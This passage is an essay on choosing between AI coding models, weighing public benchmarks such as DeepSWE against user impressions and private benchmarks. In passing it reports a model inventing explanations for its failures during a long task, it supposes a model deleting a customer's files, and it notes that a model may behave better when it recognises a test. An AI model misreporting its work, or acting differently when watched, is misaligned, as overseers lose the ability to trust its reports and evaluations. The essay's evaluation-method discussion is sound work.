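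Pooling impressions also helps if they are independent. Six employees with an r of 0.3 each would together be as accurate as the benchmark. But employees talk to each other and read the same posts about new models. If half the variance in each person's error is shared, even a thousand employees together would order only about 63% of pairs correctly.

### Dan Luu's objection

DeepSWE, a coding benchmark from the startup Datacurve, avoids several common faults. According to Epoch AI, it has 113 tasks from 91 open-source projects in five programming languages. Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch, which limits contamination, and hand-written programs check what the code does, not how the model wrote it. Each model attempts every task four times. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported at launch that GPT-5.5 scored 70%, sixteen points ahead of its nearest competitor.

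GPT-5.5 is almost certainly better than Claude Opus 4.8 at tasks like those in DeepSWE. On the leaderboard that the programmer Dan Luu examined in *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7*, GPT-5.5 scored 67% and Opus scored 54%. GPT-5.5 did better on 57 tasks and Opus on 22, and they tied on 34. If each model had been equally likely to win each of the 79 tasks that weren't ties, a split this lopsided would happen less than once in 5,000 tries. Luu nevertheless considers the DeepSWE score meaningless for choosing a model.

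Luu objects that almost none of these tasks resemble Luu's own work. Only four of the 79 tasks are in Rust, the only language in the set that Luu often uses coding agents for. In the other languages, Luu either doesn't use agents or gives them problems simple enough for any model. One of the Rust tasks vaguely resembles something Luu had done in the past year. The other three involve things like sorting files by several criteria, which Luu doesn't need.

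A single score could guide Luu's choice only if the tasks matched Luu's work in kind and proportion, and nobody can draw a representative sample of all programming. Rankings also depend on which tasks are selected. On DeepSWE, GPT-5.5 scores about as high as Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5, while on Senior SWE-Bench, Opus 4.8 scores higher than OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol. Luu finds neither result plausible as a summary of how well the models work overall.

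Luu's companion post, *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* (2026), adds that replacing a few of DeepSWE's tasks could put Opus ahead of GPT-5.5, but at least eight clear wins for GPT-5.5 would have to become clear wins for Opus. GPT-5.5's 13-point lead equals about 15 of the 113 tasks, and replacing one task can reduce that lead by two at most. A test made from Luu's own work could still put Opus ahead, because it would replace nearly all 113 tasks.

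Luu and the people Luu trusts judge models mostly by their own use and each other's impressions rather than by benchmarks. One of them, the compiler engineer Em Chu, thinks even the general mood on Twitter and Hacker News is a better guide than benchmarks, since it "at least won't be misleadingly precise".

These impressions need checking too. Luu compares people who choose a model after one good result to gamblers with lucky socks. When Luu had models speed up a program, repeating the task many times, GPT-5.5's results varied more from run to run than the average results differed between the best and worst GPT setups. Someone who tried each setup once or twice could have come to almost any conclusion.

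Luu also tested "caveman mode", which makes a model write very tersely to save money. Colleagues had recommended it from experience. After two runs of one task, it seemed to cut the average cost from about $40 to $12. After 50 runs, the average was $24 without it and $18 with it, and on other tasks the results were sometimes worse. Luu measured this because impressions weren't good enough, and they are no more reliable for choosing between two models.

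People who use models every day have seen far more than two runs, but they also know which model they are using, and they hear each other's opinions. Anyone who calls a benchmark implausible because it contradicts these opinions is assuming that the opinions are right. In METR's trial, experienced developers misjudged whether AI had sped them up, which is some reason to be cautious about that assumption, although they weren't comparing models.

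Even after this reply, Luu's point about relevance is a good reason to think that DeepSWE correlates weakly with quality on Luu's work, but it doesn't show how strongly impressions correlate with that quality. Evidence that DeepSWE is consistent doesn't show which is the better guide either. Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* fitted a formula that gives each model setup one ability and each task one difficulty, then tested it on results it had held back. When one success and one failure were chosen at random, the formula rated the success as more likely 84.5% of the time. Some of that accuracy comes from estimating which tasks are hard, and none of it shows how the models would do on tasks outside DeepSWE.

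Still, a benchmark can be informative about Luu's work even if its tasks don't resemble that work, since models that do well on one kind of task tend to do well on others. Benchmark results help most when the models are far apart. If one model solves 67% of DeepSWE and another solves 5%, Luu could safely pick the first without reading the tasks. Luu also makes an exception for very large differences in capability. Between two leading models with similar general ability, the choice depends more on the particular work.

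### A private benchmark

Users can get both relevance and fixed scoring by building a small benchmark from their own tasks, as Edward Yang recommends in *Why you should maintain a personal LLM coding benchmark* (2025). When a leading model fails a task on the first try, Yang considers saving the request and writing an automatic test based on the reason it failed. Yang can then rerun the task to test new models or check whether a change to the instructions helps.

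One of Yang's tasks involves a program that turns recordings of a computer terminal into animated images. Yang asked a model to write a version that produces plain text, and the model got the timing of the frames slightly wrong. Yang's collection builds on one by Nicholas Carlini, who took nearly 100 tests from past conversations with language models and checks most answers by running the code.

Saving only failures makes the collection unfair to the model that failed. Suppose two models each reliably solve 60% of a person's tasks, and which tasks one solves is unrelated to which the other solves. On a collection of the first model's failures, the first scores 0% and the second 60%, although they are equally good. Yang's method works well for checking whether a new prompt fixes old problems. For choosing between models, it is better to save, say, every tenth request, whether or not the model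 succeeded.

Private benchmarks are usually small, so luck affects them more. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks, and found that scores could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs. The standard deviation was over 1.5 points even with the setting that is supposed to minimize randomness in a model's output. With 25 similar tasks, it would be about 6.7 points, so a user should run each task several times.

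A user can also count the tasks on which two models differ. If there are ten and the models are equally good, a split of 8–2 or more uneven happens by luck 11% of the time, and a split of 9–1 or more uneven about 2% of the time.

The tasks should also be as long and messy as the real work. In one of Luu's small benchmarks, models wrote a program to play a board game from a single prompt, and Opus did substantially better than GPT. When Luu spent hours directing the models to build a much stronger player, GPT seemed to do better because Opus kept inventing explanations for its problems. The short test had left out the part of the job in which Opus was weak. (Luu's view of the longer job is itself an impression, so it may be wrong.)

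Companies can do this on a larger scale. In *Evals Are Broken, Use Them Anyway*, Khan (2026) describes how Cline, which makes a coding agent, paid users to share their real work and turned it into tasks. Khan criticises both people who treat scores as the whole truth and people who go only by taste, such as someone who prefers Claude Opus because "I like talking to her". Khan also recommends reading the records of failed runs. A failure may come from a broken file-reading tool or an agent that skipped its tests, and a developer can fix either without changing the model.

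Building such a test used to take a lot of work, but a coding agent can now do much of it. Willison has released smevals, a tool for running small sets of tests on different models, and suggests telling a coding agent to learn the tool and build the tests.

### Which source suits which claim

Whether to prefer a benchmark or experience depends on what one wants to claim.

| Claim | Best source | Main condition |
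|---|---|---|
| Order: A is better than B | Public benchmarks | The gap is large, or the tasks resemble the intended work |
| Trend: models are improving | The same benchmark, repeated | It isn't nearly solved, and developers haven't started training for it |
| Level: the model succeeds 80% of the time | A count of results on one's own work | The tasks are a fair sample and the standard is the real one |
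| Fitness for one job | A private benchmark, with experience as a check | The test includes the awkward parts of the job |
| Absence of a danger | No single source | Several kinds of evidence agree, including attempts to provoke the danger |

If several benchmarks rank one model above another, that is stronger evidence that it is better than a record score on a single benchmark, provided the benchmarks don't share the same faults. If two leading models are close and the benchmarks disagree, a user loses little by choosing based on price or on which one they like working with.

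Experience is especially weak on trends, because people's standards rise over time. A private benchmark with saved answers avoids this problem.

Public benchmark scores and memory are both poor guides to how often a model succeeds, even when the scores rank models correctly. A simple tally of the model's successes and failures, kept for a month, is much better.

Personal experience can sometimes overrule any benchmark score when judging whether a model is fit for a particular job. Grove and Meehl discuss a formula that gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday. It would be absurd to follow the formula if the professor had just broken a leg and was in a hip cast. For AI, the equivalent might be a model that can't open the firm's files, or one that the firm's clients forbid it to use. Such facts are easy to check, and their consequences are obvious. Grove and Meehl warn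 that experts find such exceptions far too often, and that their reasons for overruling a formula are usually much less certain than a broken leg. A feeling that a model "doesn't really understand" tax law is too uncertain to overrule a score, but it is a good reason to add some tax questions to the private benchmark.

Personal experience can show that a danger exists, but it is weak evidence that one doesn't. One confirmed case of a model deleting a customer's files proves that it can happen, whatever the benchmark results. If a model has behaved well in n independent sessions, the 95% upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour is about 3/n. After 300 sessions without misbehaviour, the true rate could still be 1%, or 10,000 incidents in a million sessions. A benchmark can include far more sessions than one person could run, and it can deliberately include the rare situations in which a model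 might misbehave. But a model that recognises the test may behave better than it would in real use, so developers also need to monitor real use.
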